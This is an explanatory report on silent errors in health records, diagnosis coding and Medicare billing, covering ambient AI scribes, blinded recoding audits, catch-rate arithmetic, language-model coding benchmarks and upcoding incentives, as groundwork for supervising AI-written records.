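# Silent errors of meaning in health records and billing before language models, and what they imply for supervising AI-written records

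## From visit to record to bill, and what a silent semantic error is

A health record is the collection of notes, orders, test results, letters and diagnosis lists that document a patient's condition and care. Clinicians use it to treat the patient, and in the United States and many other countries, hospitals also use it to work out their bills. Software has produced parts of the record for decades. Templates supply standard sentences, speech recognition turns dictation into text, coding programs propose diagnosis codes, and interfaces carry orders and results between computer systems. In the 2020s clinics added large language models, which generate text from statistical patterns in very large bodies of writing and now draft whole notes from recordings of consultations.

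Each of these tools can introduce a *silent semantic error*, an entry in the record that is well formed, that the system accepts without raising an alert, and that is false or misleading about the patient or the care given. Such errors are much older than language models, so there is some evidence of how often they happened and how many of them people caught. Using that evidence to supervise AI-written notes requires knowing where errors can enter between visit and payment, and what it takes to detect them at each point.

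### One patient, from conversation to payment

Mr Hall, an invented patient aged 71, comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and three days of breathlessness. He tells the doctor that he had a heart attack in 2019 and has had no chest pain since. She hears crackles at the base of his right lung, suspects pneumonia and admits him. He goes home four days later.

The doctor has to write this down. Before language models, she could type it, fill in a template whose default text already described a normal examination, start from the text of an earlier note (a practice known as copy-forward), or dictate. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of dictation. In back-end dictation, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, a professional transcriptionist edits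 the output, and the doctor reviews and signs the result. In front-end dictation, the doctor speaks straight into the record and corrects the text on the screen.

An *ambient scribe* records the consultation itself, so nobody dictates, and a language model drafts the note for a clinician to sign. Kuhn (2026) describes the stages in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. Microphones in a phone, tablet or laptop pick up the sound of the room, and the device converts it into numbers. Speech recognition turns these into a transcript, and further processing attributes each stretch of talk to a speaker. The language model then turns the transcript into a draft in the required format. Each later stage works only from the output of the one before, so the crackles in Mr Hall's lung can reach the draft only if the doctor mentions them aloud. Kuhn also warns that if the software attributes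 a sentence to the wrong person, a doctor's question can become the patient's statement, or a relative's illness can be recorded as the patient's.

Note Buddy, the tool in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, is a simple case. Singapore General Hospital built it in-house from speech recognition and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Stanford Health Care integrated a commercial scribe into its existing record system. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the doctor there records from a phone app, and within minutes the draft fills four parts of the note: history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. Clinicians can embed those parts in their old templates, so one note may contain both generated and template text. A further section states that the clinician reviewed the draft, but it doesn't show what the review caught. Some scribes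 also draft referrals and letters to patients, and the integrated ones can fill in fields of the record, as *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* describes.

Meanwhile the doctor orders a chest X-ray, blood tests and an antibiotic. Ordering software offers her pick-lists and preset bundles. Interfaces then send the orders to radiology, the laboratory and the pharmacy, and return the results. Hospitals had all of this before language models.

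After Mr Hall goes home, a coder translates his chart into diagnosis and procedure codes, usually with software that looks up terms or proposes codes from the text. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the current US rules for diagnosis codes in *ICD 10 CM October 1 2026 FY27 Guidelines* (2026). Under these rules, a provider's statement that a patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, and the coder does not check it against clinical criteria. If documents in the chart conflict, the coder should ask the provider. A coder who follows these rules will therefore pass on an error in the note unless something else in the chart contradicts it.

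A program called the Grouper then assigns the stay to a payment category, called a diagnosis-related group (DRG), using the codes and a few facts such as age, sex and discharge status. The hospital sends a claim to Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most Americans over 65, and a contractor pays a sum that depends largely on the DRG. The ambient scribe isn't involved in these last steps, but it may have written text that the coder reads.

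### Telling a silent semantic error from its neighbours

Suppose that at some point the year drops out of Mr Hall's history, leaving only "myocardial infarction", the medical term for a heart attack. The claim goes out with code I21.9, acute myocardial infarction, unspecified, instead of I25.2, old myocardial infarction. CDC reserves the acute codes for an infarction no more than four weeks old, so the claim now describes a man who had a heart attack within the past four weeks. This silent semantic error is also *miscoding*, the assignment of a code that the record does not support, if the year appears elsewhere in the chart. If the signed note itself describes a recent heart attack, the coder has coded the note correctly and the error is in the note.

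A rejected entry differs from a silent error because somebody learns of it. *Electronic Health Care Claims*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, describes three levels of checks. The contractor's software first tests whether a batch of claims meets the basic requirements of the national claim standard, and it returns the entire batch if the test fails. It then tests each claim against the standard's detailed implementation rules and returns only the faulty claims. The final checks apply Medicare's own coverage and payment policies, and a failure there can lead to a correction or a denial. In every case, the sender receives a response that identifies the error or the reason for the denial.

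Typing slips are also usually harmless because the reader sees them. One transcriptionist in the study by Zhou and colleagues typed that the doctor had counselled "hom" about the risk of infection, which anyone can correct. But the cause of an error does not determine whether a reader will notice it. Speech recognition also inserted the word "no" into a dictated finding, so that an obstruction of the bile duct became the absence of one, and it turned a 17-year-old patient into a 70-year-old. Both sentences read normally. Ambient scribes likewise make both obvious and silent errors. A Dutch-language scribe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* rendered the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care), which any cardiologist would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" for a heart patient who had talked about a past cancer.

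Honest differences of judgement are harder to distinguish from errors. Suppose Mr Hall had both pneumonia and acute respiratory failure when he arrived, and both were equally responsible for his admission. The CDC guidelines allow the coder to list either one first, unless a more specific rule sets the order. Two coders can therefore choose differently without either making an error, though the payments may differ. An audit that treats the second coder's choice as the truth will still count the difference as an error.

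Correct coding can also mislead when a diagnosis is uncertain. If the doctor's final diagnosis is "probable pneumonia", the coder of a hospital stay must, under the guidelines, code pneumonia as if it were established. For an outpatient visit, the coder must code the symptoms or findings instead. The inpatient coder has made no error, but a researcher who later counts confirmed cases of pneumonia from the codes will get the wrong number.

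Fraud differs from error in intent. If someone at the hospital knows that the heart attack happened in 2019 and enters I21.9 for the money, the claim is identical to one that results from a lost date. Either can be *upcoding*, which is coding that raises payment above what the patient's condition or the care given supports. An investigator can't tell fraud from error by the claim alone, and has to look at what people knew and what they did across many patients.

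### Why the checks accept a plausible wrong code

CMS designed the Grouper on the assumption that its input is accurate. According to CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025), the program does not check the data for accuracy, and only extreme inconsistencies prevent it from assigning a category. A separate program, the Medicare Code Editor, therefore screens hospital claims for incorrect billing data.

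The Editor looks up each code in a table of valid codes, and the contractor returns any claim with a code that is not in the table. The Editor also checks codes against the patient's age. The agency's examples of a conflict are a 5-year-old with an enlarged prostate and a 78-year-old who delivers a baby. A maternity code on Mr Hall's claim would fail this check, because the Editor allows such codes only for patients aged 9 to 64. CMS deactivated the Editor's check for conflicts with the patient's sex in October 2024, so some impossible entries, such as a maternity code for a 50-year-old man, now pass both the table and age checks.

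I21.9 is a valid code, and a man of 71 can have an acute heart attack. To reject the code, the Editor would need the date of the heart attack, but its inputs are age, sex, discharge status, discharge date, and up to 25 diagnoses and 25 procedures. The true claim and the false one are both consistent with these inputs, so any rule that blocked the code at 71 would also block every real acute heart attack at that age.

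More elaborate checks have the same limit. One procedure code means more than 96 consecutive hours on a ventilator, and the Editor checks for claims where the hospital stay was too short for that code. If a patient spent ten days in hospital but only two on a ventilator, the check misses the wrong code because the stay was long enough. Another check, in force since April 2022, flags certain codes that leave the side of the body unspecified when a more specific code exists. A hospital that omits the side because nobody recorded it gets a message and must explain, but the check doesn't detect left entered for right.

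The Editor is still useful. For example, it finds a diagnosis that the hospital has listed twice, and the contractor deletes the duplicate, which might otherwise have moved the stay into a higher-severity category. Outpatient claims go through the same kind of tests. CMS's *Detailed Non-OPPS Program Edits* lists triggers that include invalid codes and ages outside a code's range.

People who study data quality have terms for this gap. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework for the Secondary Use* (2016) divides the quality of health record data into conformance, completeness and plausibility. It also distinguishes verification, which uses the organisation's own data, from validation, which compares data with an accepted gold standard. Mr Hall's false code has the right format, fills its field and is believable for his age, so it would fail only at validation. A later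 review, *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, puts correctness under a separate heading, data performance, rather than among its data-quality properties.

### Counting what escapes

Format checks cannot find these errors, so people (and lately other software) have to look for them by comparing the record with something else. The *catch rate* of a check is the share of the errors present that it removes, and an *escaped error* is one that is still in the record afterwards. If N errors are present and the catch rate is d, then N(1 − d) escape.

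If two successive checks catch errors at rates d1 and d2, N(1 − d1)(1 − d2) of N errors escape both, but only if the checks fail independently. Independence means that the second check is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

Suppose a batch of draft notes contains 100 errors. The doctors' review before signing catches 80% of them, and an auditor working alone on the same drafts would catch 50%. If the two checks fail independently, 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 errors escape. If the 50 errors the auditor can catch are all among the 80 the doctors have already removed, the audit adds nothing and 20 escape. If those 50 include all 20 errors the doctors missed, none escape. A formula that holds in every case must use the second check's catch rate on the errors the first check missed, which few studies measure.

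Checks are likely to fail together, because some errors are hard for everyone to see and two checks that rely on the same inadequate information will miss the same errors. The Medicare Code Editor has a catch rate of zero for Mr Hall's lost year, so running it a second time would not catch the error either.

In a study by Zhou and colleagues, two annotators, a linguist and a medical student, separately marked the errors in 33 transcribed notes. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were found by both. One of them missed each of the other 158, although both were trained and their whole task was to find errors. Most of these 158 were small changes to ordinary words, but 32 concerned clinical information. If each annotator found about 250 errors, each caught roughly 68% of those the other found. If they also missed errors independently of each other, the notes contained about 365 errors,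 and both annotators missed about 36. If errors that are hard for one reader to find are also hard for the other, the true total is higher.

### The baseline, and the errors missing from it

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing N, and finding N requires a *reference standard*. This is an independent account of what happened, such as an audio recording, direct observation or the full chart, that someone can check the record against. Zhou and colleagues had a student transcribe each physician's dictation from the original audio, playing it repeatedly at different speeds, and settled doubtful passages from the medical record. This revealed an error that no one in the chain had noticed. A physician had dictated oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped the abbreviation, the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the physician signed a normal-looking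 entry for an opioid around the clock.

A *baseline* here is the number of errors and the catch rates under the earlier arrangement, measured against a reference standard. An ambient scribe and its reviewers have to match or beat it. The choice of standard determines which errors the baseline can include. Comparing a note with a recording of the dictation reveals only errors made after the physician spoke. If she dictated the wrong leg, the note matches the recording and the error isn't counted. Similarly, an audit that compares codes with the chart misses errors in the chart itself.

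Observing the visit itself avoids this but can raise privacy concerns. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* compared emergency physicians' notes at two sites with observations and recordings of their visits. The researchers collected 240 encounters from 12 physicians over about a year. When they revealed that the study had involved some deception, three physicians withdrew over privacy, which left 180 encounters with a median length of under seven minutes.

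Most of the earlier evidence therefore rests on narrower standards and leaves out errors that nobody looked for. Leaving them out also makes catch rates too high. Suppose a study's notes contain 80 known errors and reviewers removed 60 of them, for a catch rate of 75%. If the notes also held 40 errors that the study's method could not detect, and reviewers removed none of those, the real rate was 50%, and 60 errors escaped instead of 20. The distortion is worst in comparisons across technologies. Where the vendor or hospital keeps the recording of the conversation, a researcher can check every line of a scribe's draft against it. Most typed and templated notes never had a recording, so the scribe can show a higher error rate even when the two sets of notes are equally wrong.

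## Wrong diagnosis and procedure codes

Coding is easier to audit than any other step between visit and payment, because the chart is kept and a second coder can code it again. Since the early years of DRG payment, auditors have used *blinded recoding*, in which the second coder does not see the first coder's codes. Most of the errors they found were in choosing which conditions to report and in what order, and few were wrong codes for the right condition.

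### How a chart becomes codes

To code a hospital stay, a coder reads the chart and lists the conditions and procedures to report. She looks up each one in the index of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), then confirms the code in the full list, whose notes state what the code excludes. She must also choose the principal diagnosis, which US rules define as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission. The other conditions become secondary diagnoses. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025) tested Easy-ICD, a program that suggests five to seven codes for a note, from which the coder picks.

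Diagnosis codes can each be true and still mislead if they are listed in the wrong order. The *National DRG Validation Study* (1988), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the example of a patient with chronic lung disease who enters hospital for acute bronchitis. With bronchitis as the principal diagnosis, the stay fell into a diagnosis-related group (DRG) with a payment weight of 0.7996. With the chronic disease first, the weight was 1.0412, or 30% more. The patient has both conditions, but listing the chronic disease first misstates why he was admitted.

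Secondary diagnoses are more often missing. CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014), a report on audits of English hospitals, describes them as consistently under-recorded, especially less familiar items such as a patient's use of anticoagulants. At 24% of the audited NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals), limitations of the coding software caused errors, for instance by capping the number of diagnoses or not accepting the fifth digit of a code. At another trust, the administration system calculated patients' ages wrongly, which accounted for 95% of the age errors in the audit.

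A vague code can be correct and still omit information that is in the chart. In the classification that Medicare used in the 1970s, 560.9 meant an intestinal obstruction of unspecified cause, and 560.1 meant one due to paralysis of the bowel. A coder who stopped reading early would choose 560.9 even if the cause appeared later in the chart.

Coders also encounter wording they have no authority to interpret. English guidance requires some secondary conditions on every claim and allows others only if they are clinically relevant to the stay. According to CHKS, doctors wrote down conditions without marking which were relevant, which only a clinician can decide, so coders coded whatever the notes contained. Coders also misread terms, such as taking "empyema" (pus around the lung) for "emphysema" (damaged air sacs).

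### What recoding found

In the 1970s, before Medicare paid by diagnosis, hospitals described the diagnosis on the claim and Medicare's staff coded it. A field team from the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, made new abstracts of 4,745 hospital records and compared them with Medicare's data. Admission dates, discharge dates and sex matched in more than 99% of cases, but the principal diagnosis matched to four digits in only 57.2%. The reviewers judged the new abstract correct in 35.7% of all cases and Medicare's record correct in 2.3%. In another 4.6% they accepted either diagnosis, usually because two people could honestly disagree about which condition was the principal one.

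Agreement depended heavily on the disease. It was 97.3% for cataract and 36.8% for chronic ischaemic heart disease, which often comes with other illnesses. For acute heart attacks, it was 84.9% when the patient had no other diagnosis and 63.1% when they did. The Institute of Medicine also traced mismatches to the hospitals' claim forms. In about 70% of the mismatches, the form already misdescribed the patient, and in about three-quarters of those cases, Medicare's coders had accurately coded the wrong diagnosis they received.

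Medicare introduced DRG payment in October 1983, which made a hospital's payment depend on the principal diagnosis it chose. To check hospitals' coding, the HHS Office of Inspector General drew 80 hospitals at random from each of three size groups, dropped one that had left Medicare, and sampled up to 30 stays from each of the remaining 239. Clerks covered the hospital's codes with tape on all 7,050 charts. A trained record technician then coded each chart, and Medicare's Grouper program converted the new codes into a DRG. The technicians had instructions to ignore marginal problems and honest differences of judgement. If the DRG still differed from the one Medicare had paid, a physician who did not know the assigned codes reviewed the record. A second blind recoding of 5% of the sample, by a different technician, showed no significant discrepancies.

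The DRG was wrong in 1,374 stays, or 20.8% after weighting for hospital size. Of these errors, 61.7% favoured the hospital. The doctor's choice of diagnosis or procedure caused 48% of the errors, the order of the codes caused 27%, and a wrong code for a correctly worded diagnosis caused only 12%. Coders were supposed to challenge a doctor's unsupported choice, but some hospitals coded from the chart's front sheet alone, so nobody compared that choice with the rest of the record.

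The HHS Office of Inspector General's *National DRG Validation Study Update* repeated the study for stays in 1988. The inspectors selected 2,680 stays and obtained 2,451 records, which coders from the American Medical Record Association recoded blind. Of these, 14.7% had a wrong DRG. Because the 1985 sample had a different design, the inspectors reweighted it to match the 1988 sample. This gave a 1985 error rate of 18.4%, so the improvement was smaller than in the unadjusted figures.

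The share of errors favouring the hospital also fell, from 61.7% in 1985 to 50.7% (183 of 361) in 1988. If each error were equally likely to go either way, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the 1988 one about four times in five. The 1988 errors therefore show no clear tendency to favour either side, although a true share anywhere from about 46% to 56% would fit the data. The 1985 share is more than eight standard deviations from an even split. Both calculations ignore the clustering of stays within hospitals.

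But the even split in 1988 combined two opposite tendencies. Doctors' wrong diagnoses caused 227 of the errors, and only 43.2% of those favoured the hospital. Wrong ordering caused 96, and 66.7% of those favoured the hospital. By chance alone, a split as uneven as the one for doctors' errors would occur about once in 20 times, and one as uneven as the one for ordering errors less than once in 500. Overpayments and underpayments each came to more than $2.5 billion nationally and almost cancelled out. Recoding alone cannot show whether money drove the ordering errors.

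England began similar audits when it started paying hospitals by activity. From 2007 the Audit Commission, then the public spending watchdog, checked random samples in four specialties at every hospital trust. The coding error rate fell from 16% to 11% over three years, according to *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain*, a report from HFMA, the association of health service finance staff. The commission found no systematic gaming, and the errors had almost no net effect on payment.

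By 2013/14 the programme was focusing on trusts that looked likely to code badly. CHKS audited 8,990 episodes of care at 50 trusts, 40 chosen for this reason and ten at random. The report says errors changed the payment for an average of 7.0% of stays, ranging from 1.1% at the best trust to 45.8% at the worst. But the ten random trusts averaged 7.1% and the 40 at-risk trusts 9.5%, so the mean of all 50 must be about 9%, not 7.0%. As in the US in 1988, overpayments and underpayments nearly cancelled out. The errors had a gross value of 4.1% of the sample's total value and a net value of 0.1%.

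A recent blinded study from Malaysia shows that the problem persists beyond the early years of these payment systems. In *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026) had a medical officer and coding experts recode 445 stays from 2023 at a teaching hospital. The hospital's coders had recorded the wrong principal diagnosis in 23.6% of the stays. They got it right in 81.4% of cases when the discharge summary stated a clear principal diagnosis, but in only about 40% when it did not. The coders' education and length of service made no significant difference.

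### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The error rates for England in 2010 (11%), the United States in 1988 (14.7%) and Malaysia in 2023 (23.6%) can't be used to rank the countries' coding accuracy because they measure different things. The English figure is evidently the share of codes that were wrong, the American one is the share of stays with a wrong payment group, and the Malaysian one is the share of stays with a wrong principal diagnosis. If a stay has ten codes and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Many of those errors will leave the payment group unchanged.

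Two further audits show the size of the effect because they measured the same records in two ways. In *Incidence of Clinical Coding Errors and Implications on Casemix Reimbursement*, Zafirah, Nur and colleagues (2017) recoded 464 records at the Malaysian hospital that Azzeri and colleagues later studied. *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* reports on 133,922 cases from hospitals in Crete.

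| Audit | One way of counting | Another way, same audit |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 15 diagnosis groups | 38.1% of principal diagnoses differed at four digits | 28.3% differed when sorted into broad groups |
| CHKS | 10.8% of codes wrong (average across trusts) | 7.0% of stays changed payment |
| Zafirah and colleagues | 89.4% of records had at least one wrong code | 49.8% had a wrong primary diagnosis |
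| *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* | 21.8% of cases needed code changes | 6.7% changed DRG |

Audits also report different error rates because they sample differently and apply different standards. A programme that seeks out weak trusts will report more errors than one that samples at random. American recoders ignored honest differences of judgement, and an audit that counted these as errors would have reported a higher rate from the same charts. The two Malaysian studies found 49.8% and 23.6% of principal diagnoses wrong at the same hospital, but this doesn't prove that coding there improved, because the reviewers used different procedures.

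### What a second coder can and cannot see

Medicare had paid all 1,374 of the misassigned stays in the 1985 sample. In each case the doctor had attested that the diagnoses were correct, the hospital had coded them, and the claim had passed the Medicare Code Editor. These silent errors were found only because reviewers recoded the stays from the charts without seeing the original codes. Hiding the codes matters because a reviewer who sees a plausible code is likely to look for reasons to accept it.

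Automated screening does not replace this. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes rules that checked 17,138 coding items in South Korea and flagged 576 as suspicious. Coders confirmed an error in 50 of those, or 8.7%. A hospital can use that rate to estimate how much work the alerts will cause, but calculating the share of errors the rules catch would require knowing how many of the 16,562 unflagged items were also wrong.

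Recoding misses errors in the chart itself. If Mr Hall's signed note lists his old heart attack as recent, both coders will assign I21.9, a code for an acute heart attack. Recoding also misses false sentences that came from a template or a copied note.

A reviewer can still catch a doctor's mistake if parts of the chart conflict. The HHS Office of Inspector General gives the example of a patient discharged with a diagnosis of acute pancreatitis whose chart mentions no pain or pain medication and shows a normal level of the enzyme that pancreatitis raises. A reviewer would suspect that the pancreatitis was in the past. This check works only because nurses, laboratories and pharmacies made separate entries, and an auditor who reads a single document can't compare them.

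The source auditors use can also limit which errors they find. In the Malaysian study by Azzeri and colleagues, the reviewers coded from the discharge summary, so a diagnosis missing from the summary could not count as an error. Tsopra, Peckham and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of three discharge coding methods*, measured how much such a summary can leave out. For 107 patients from respiratory wards in Leeds, the doctor who had treated each patient listed the diagnoses from the case notes, test results and personal knowledge, and a coder converted the list into codes. This reference standard draws on somewhat more than the chart, but it still depends on what the doctor noticed and remembered.

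Coding from the summary alone missed 52% of all codes that appeared on either list, and coding with the full case notes missed 41%. Among the 73 patients whose stays the payment software could group, 42% had the wrong payment group with the summary alone and 31% with the notes, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small sample. The missing codes are more important because an audit that took the summary as the truth would not detect omissions of this size.

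### Language models as coders

For language models, as for human coders, matching a phrase to a code is easier than deciding which codes a chart supports. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models received short clinical expressions in Portuguese, together with candidate codes from a search engine, and 28 of them had F1 scores above 80 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's codes that are in the reference set) and recall (the share of the reference codes that the model found). In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, fine-tuned models gave the exact code for 97% of code descriptions, but for only 69.2% of clinical notes, even after further training.

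Whole hospital stays are harder still. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on discharge summaries from an American hospital, letting them search the code book and official guidelines while choosing codes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58 on common codes and 35 on rare ones when judged against the hospital coders' codes. It scored 61 and 56 inside CodeSeeker, a system with fixed steps that *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) introduced. But CodeSeeker scored 3 or less on injuries and on codes for how and where a patient was hurt. Coding rules often require a place-of-occurrence code even when nothing in the note would prompt a reader to look for one.

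Yock and colleagues' software blocked any code the model had not first found in the code book, so invented codes could not get through. Yet in the injury set, 74% to 95% of the wrong codes, depending on the model, were ones it had looked up in full before submitting. Looking up a code confirms that it exists and what it means, much as the Medicare Code Editor's table does, but not that the patient has the condition.

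These scores somewhat understate the models' performance, because hospital coders had the whole record and sometimes coded conditions that the summary never mentions. Newer models may also score differently. A more basic problem is that a single coder's choices are a poor definition of the right answer, as *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two human teams had coded the same 110 outpatient notes, and only 73% of the codes that either team assigned came from both. Agreement rose only to 77% after clinical coders removed every code they considered indefensible.

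In one case the two teams had no code in common. They coded the same constipation differently, and the first team added the patient's vaccination status while the second added quadriplegia. A professional auditor found all four codes defensible. That is a generous standard, since someone who saw only the first team's codes would not learn that the patient was quadriplegic.

Shing and colleagues call these habits coding style and describe them to the model in words, such as how many of a patient's problems to code and how far to infer a diagnosis from test results. Across five datasets, four ways of prompting Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 39 and 49 without this description and between 52 and 56 with it. Measured against one of the two human teams, the simplest prompt's score rose from 48 to 70. The other team's 73% agreement corresponds to an F1 between 73 and 84, depending on how the overlap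 varies from note to note. Once told the local habits, the model came close to the human range but stayed below it. For inpatient summaries, the kind of record behind DRG payment, the score fell from 49 to 46 with the description.

In practice, people usually choose the final codes. Chomutare and colleagues had 15 health workers code Swedish notes with and without Easy-ICD, in randomised order. The tool suggests codes, partly using a small language model. Accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it on longer notes, and 70% and 60% on shorter ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the tool cut the median time for longer notes by 46%. The reference codes came mainly from one senior coder, so the unaided scores of about 60% partly reflect differences in coding style.

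Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, ran a larger trial in Taiwan, where ten certified coders handled 10,688 discharge summaries over 13 weeks. The coders worked faster with AI suggestions. The best model scored 78 at the hospital whose records it was trained on and 64 at a second hospital. The trial took its reference codes from routine work, and by the last month coders were using AI for 91% of the summaries in that work. Any wrong suggestion a coder accepted would therefore count as correct, and only blinded recoding of those charts could show how often that happened.

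## Codes that raise payment

The recoding studies of the 1980s could not show whether financial incentives caused the errors that favoured hospitals. Economists have approached that question by tracking the codes of whole populations as payment rules changed. They measure *coding intensity*, the average severity or complexity recorded in a population's codes. Upcoding raises it, but it also rises when patients are sicker or when clinicians start to record illnesses they used to leave out.

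### How a code changes the payment

For a hospital stay, Medicare multiplies the hospital's base rate by the weight of the stay's DRG. Many illnesses have two or three DRGs that differ only in whether the claim lists a complicating condition and how serious that condition is. If, in round numbers, the base rate is $7,000 and pneumonia has a weight of 0.8 without complications and 1.3 with a major one, the hospital receives $5,600 or $9,100. Medicare counts an acute heart attack as a major complication and an old one as no complication, so omitting the year from Mr Hall's history would raise the hospital's payment by $3,500.

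A doctor bills an office visit at one of five levels for an existing patient, or one of four for a new patient. Since 2021 the level has depended on either the complexity of the medical decisions or the total time spent. Each level is assigned a number of relative value units (RVUs), a measure of billed work, and Medicare pays a fixed amount per unit, about $32 in 2025. If Mr Hall comes back to have his lungs checked and the doctor also changes his heart medication, the visit may justify a higher level. An auditor can confirm the higher level only if the note mentions the heart medication.

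Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to traditional Medicare. It covered 55% of eligible people in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. The government pays a private insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the member's care. The sum is a base rate multiplied by a risk score. The score starts from the member's age and sex and rises by a set weight for each group of serious conditions that clinicians recorded in the previous year.

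CMS will keep its existing risk model, which it calls the 2024 model, for 2027 (Rajan, 2026, *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*). In CMS's published table of weights, heart failure that is neither acute nor end-stage adds 0.360 to the raw risk score of a member over 65 who lives at home and is not also on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. Suppose Mr Hall belongs to a private plan, and his age, sex and genuine conditions give him a raw score of 0.800. If somebody enters heart failure in his record by mistake, his score rises to 1.160.

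CMS then divides the score by a normalisation factor, 1.079 for 2027, which keeps the average score in traditional Medicare close to 1. It also deducts 5.9% to offset the heavier coding in private plans. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* reports that CMS is keeping this deduction, the smallest the law allows, for 2027.

- Without heart failure: 0.800 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941 = 0.698
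- With heart failure: 1.160 ÷ 1.079 × 0.941 = 1.012

At a base rate of $1,000 a month, the mistake raises the payment to the insurer from $698 to $1,012 a month, an increase of about $3,770 a year. The insurer receives the extra money even if nobody treats Mr Hall for heart failure.

The deduction is the same for every plan. A plan that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does loses 5.9%, while a plan that codes 20% more heavily still gains 13% (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.129). The weights cause a related problem. Patil and Schmidt of Georgetown University explain that CMS estimated them from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. The weight for heart failure therefore reflects what patients cost when doctors in traditional Medicare recorded it. An insurer that searches its members' charts for milder cases gets the same weight for people who cost less.

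The person who writes the note doesn't always receive the extra money. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) point out in *Policy brief* that the clinic is paid directly for a higher visit level, but the insurer receives the payment for a higher risk score. A doctor gains from the score only if the contract with the insurer shares that revenue.

### Evidence from whole populations

Donald Simborg named the problem in *DRG Creep* (1981), two years before Medicare began paying by DRG. He used the term for a deliberate and systematic shift in the mix of cases a hospital reports, made to raise its payment. His article warned about the incentive but came too early to measure how Medicare's hospitals would respond.

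*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) measured how hospitals responded to a change in Medicare's prices. Many DRGs came in pairs, and before 1988 a patient qualified for the better-paid one by having complications or being at least 70. Medicare then dropped the age test and recalculated the prices, which widened the price gap much more in some pairs than in others. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, moved more patients into the better-paid DRG where the gap had widened most, but did not treat those patients more intensively. Patients are unlikely to have become sicker in exactly the illnesses whose price gaps had grown, so this is good evidence that the price changes affected coding. But hospitals with more to gain may also have looked harder for real complications, and the study cannot distinguish those from invented ones.

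Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, measured the share of Medicare patients with pneumonia and other lung infections whom hospitals placed in the highest-paying DRG. From 1989 to 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership. A change of owner does not make pneumonia worse, but it could bring in managers who correct years of careless undercoding as well as managers who inflate the codes.

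Comparing private plans with traditional Medicare is harder, because healthier people may choose the private plans. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by using the average risk score of everybody on Medicare in a county. When people switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the county's average health stays the same, so its average score should too. But average scores rose where private plans gained members. They estimated that the same person would have a score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. They could not tell whether the plans recorded too much or traditional Medicare recorded too little.

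MedPAC reaches a similar figure for 2026. It projects that risk scores in private plans will be about 10% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare, down from 14% in 2024. It attributes the fall mainly to CMS's newer risk model, which reduces the effect of coding differences. After the 5.9% deduction, an excess of about 4% remains (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035), which MedPAC expects to cost $22 billion. Insurers differ widely. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded too lightly to offset the deduction, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare.

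MedPAC says the causes of the difference in coding include fraud, more complete recording by private plans and incomplete recording in traditional Medicare, and that the available data often cannot separate them. Other organisations omit that qualification. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an earlier MedPAC estimate as $40 billion of overpayment due to "upcoding", and the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, uses the same word for the difference.

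The size of the difference is also disputed. In *MedPAC*, a memo for an alliance that advocates for Medicare Advantage, Buck (2026) cites an analysis in which CMS leaders estimate it at only 1.5% to 2%. If that range is measured on the same basis as MedPAC's 4%, the cost would still be roughly $8 billion to $11 billion a year.

### Chart reviews that only add codes

Insurers can raise their risk scores by paying coders to reread members' charts. An even-handed review would add diagnoses that the doctors failed to code and withdraw codes that the chart does not support, while a one-directional review only adds diagnoses.

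Such a review can make payment less accurate even if every code it adds is true. Suppose a set of charts contains 60 missing diagnoses and 60 unsupported ones, all with the same effect on payment. The errors cancel out, so the government pays the insurer the right total. A review that corrected all 120 errors would leave that total unchanged, but one that only added the 60 missing diagnoses would make the government overpay for the 60 unsupported ones.

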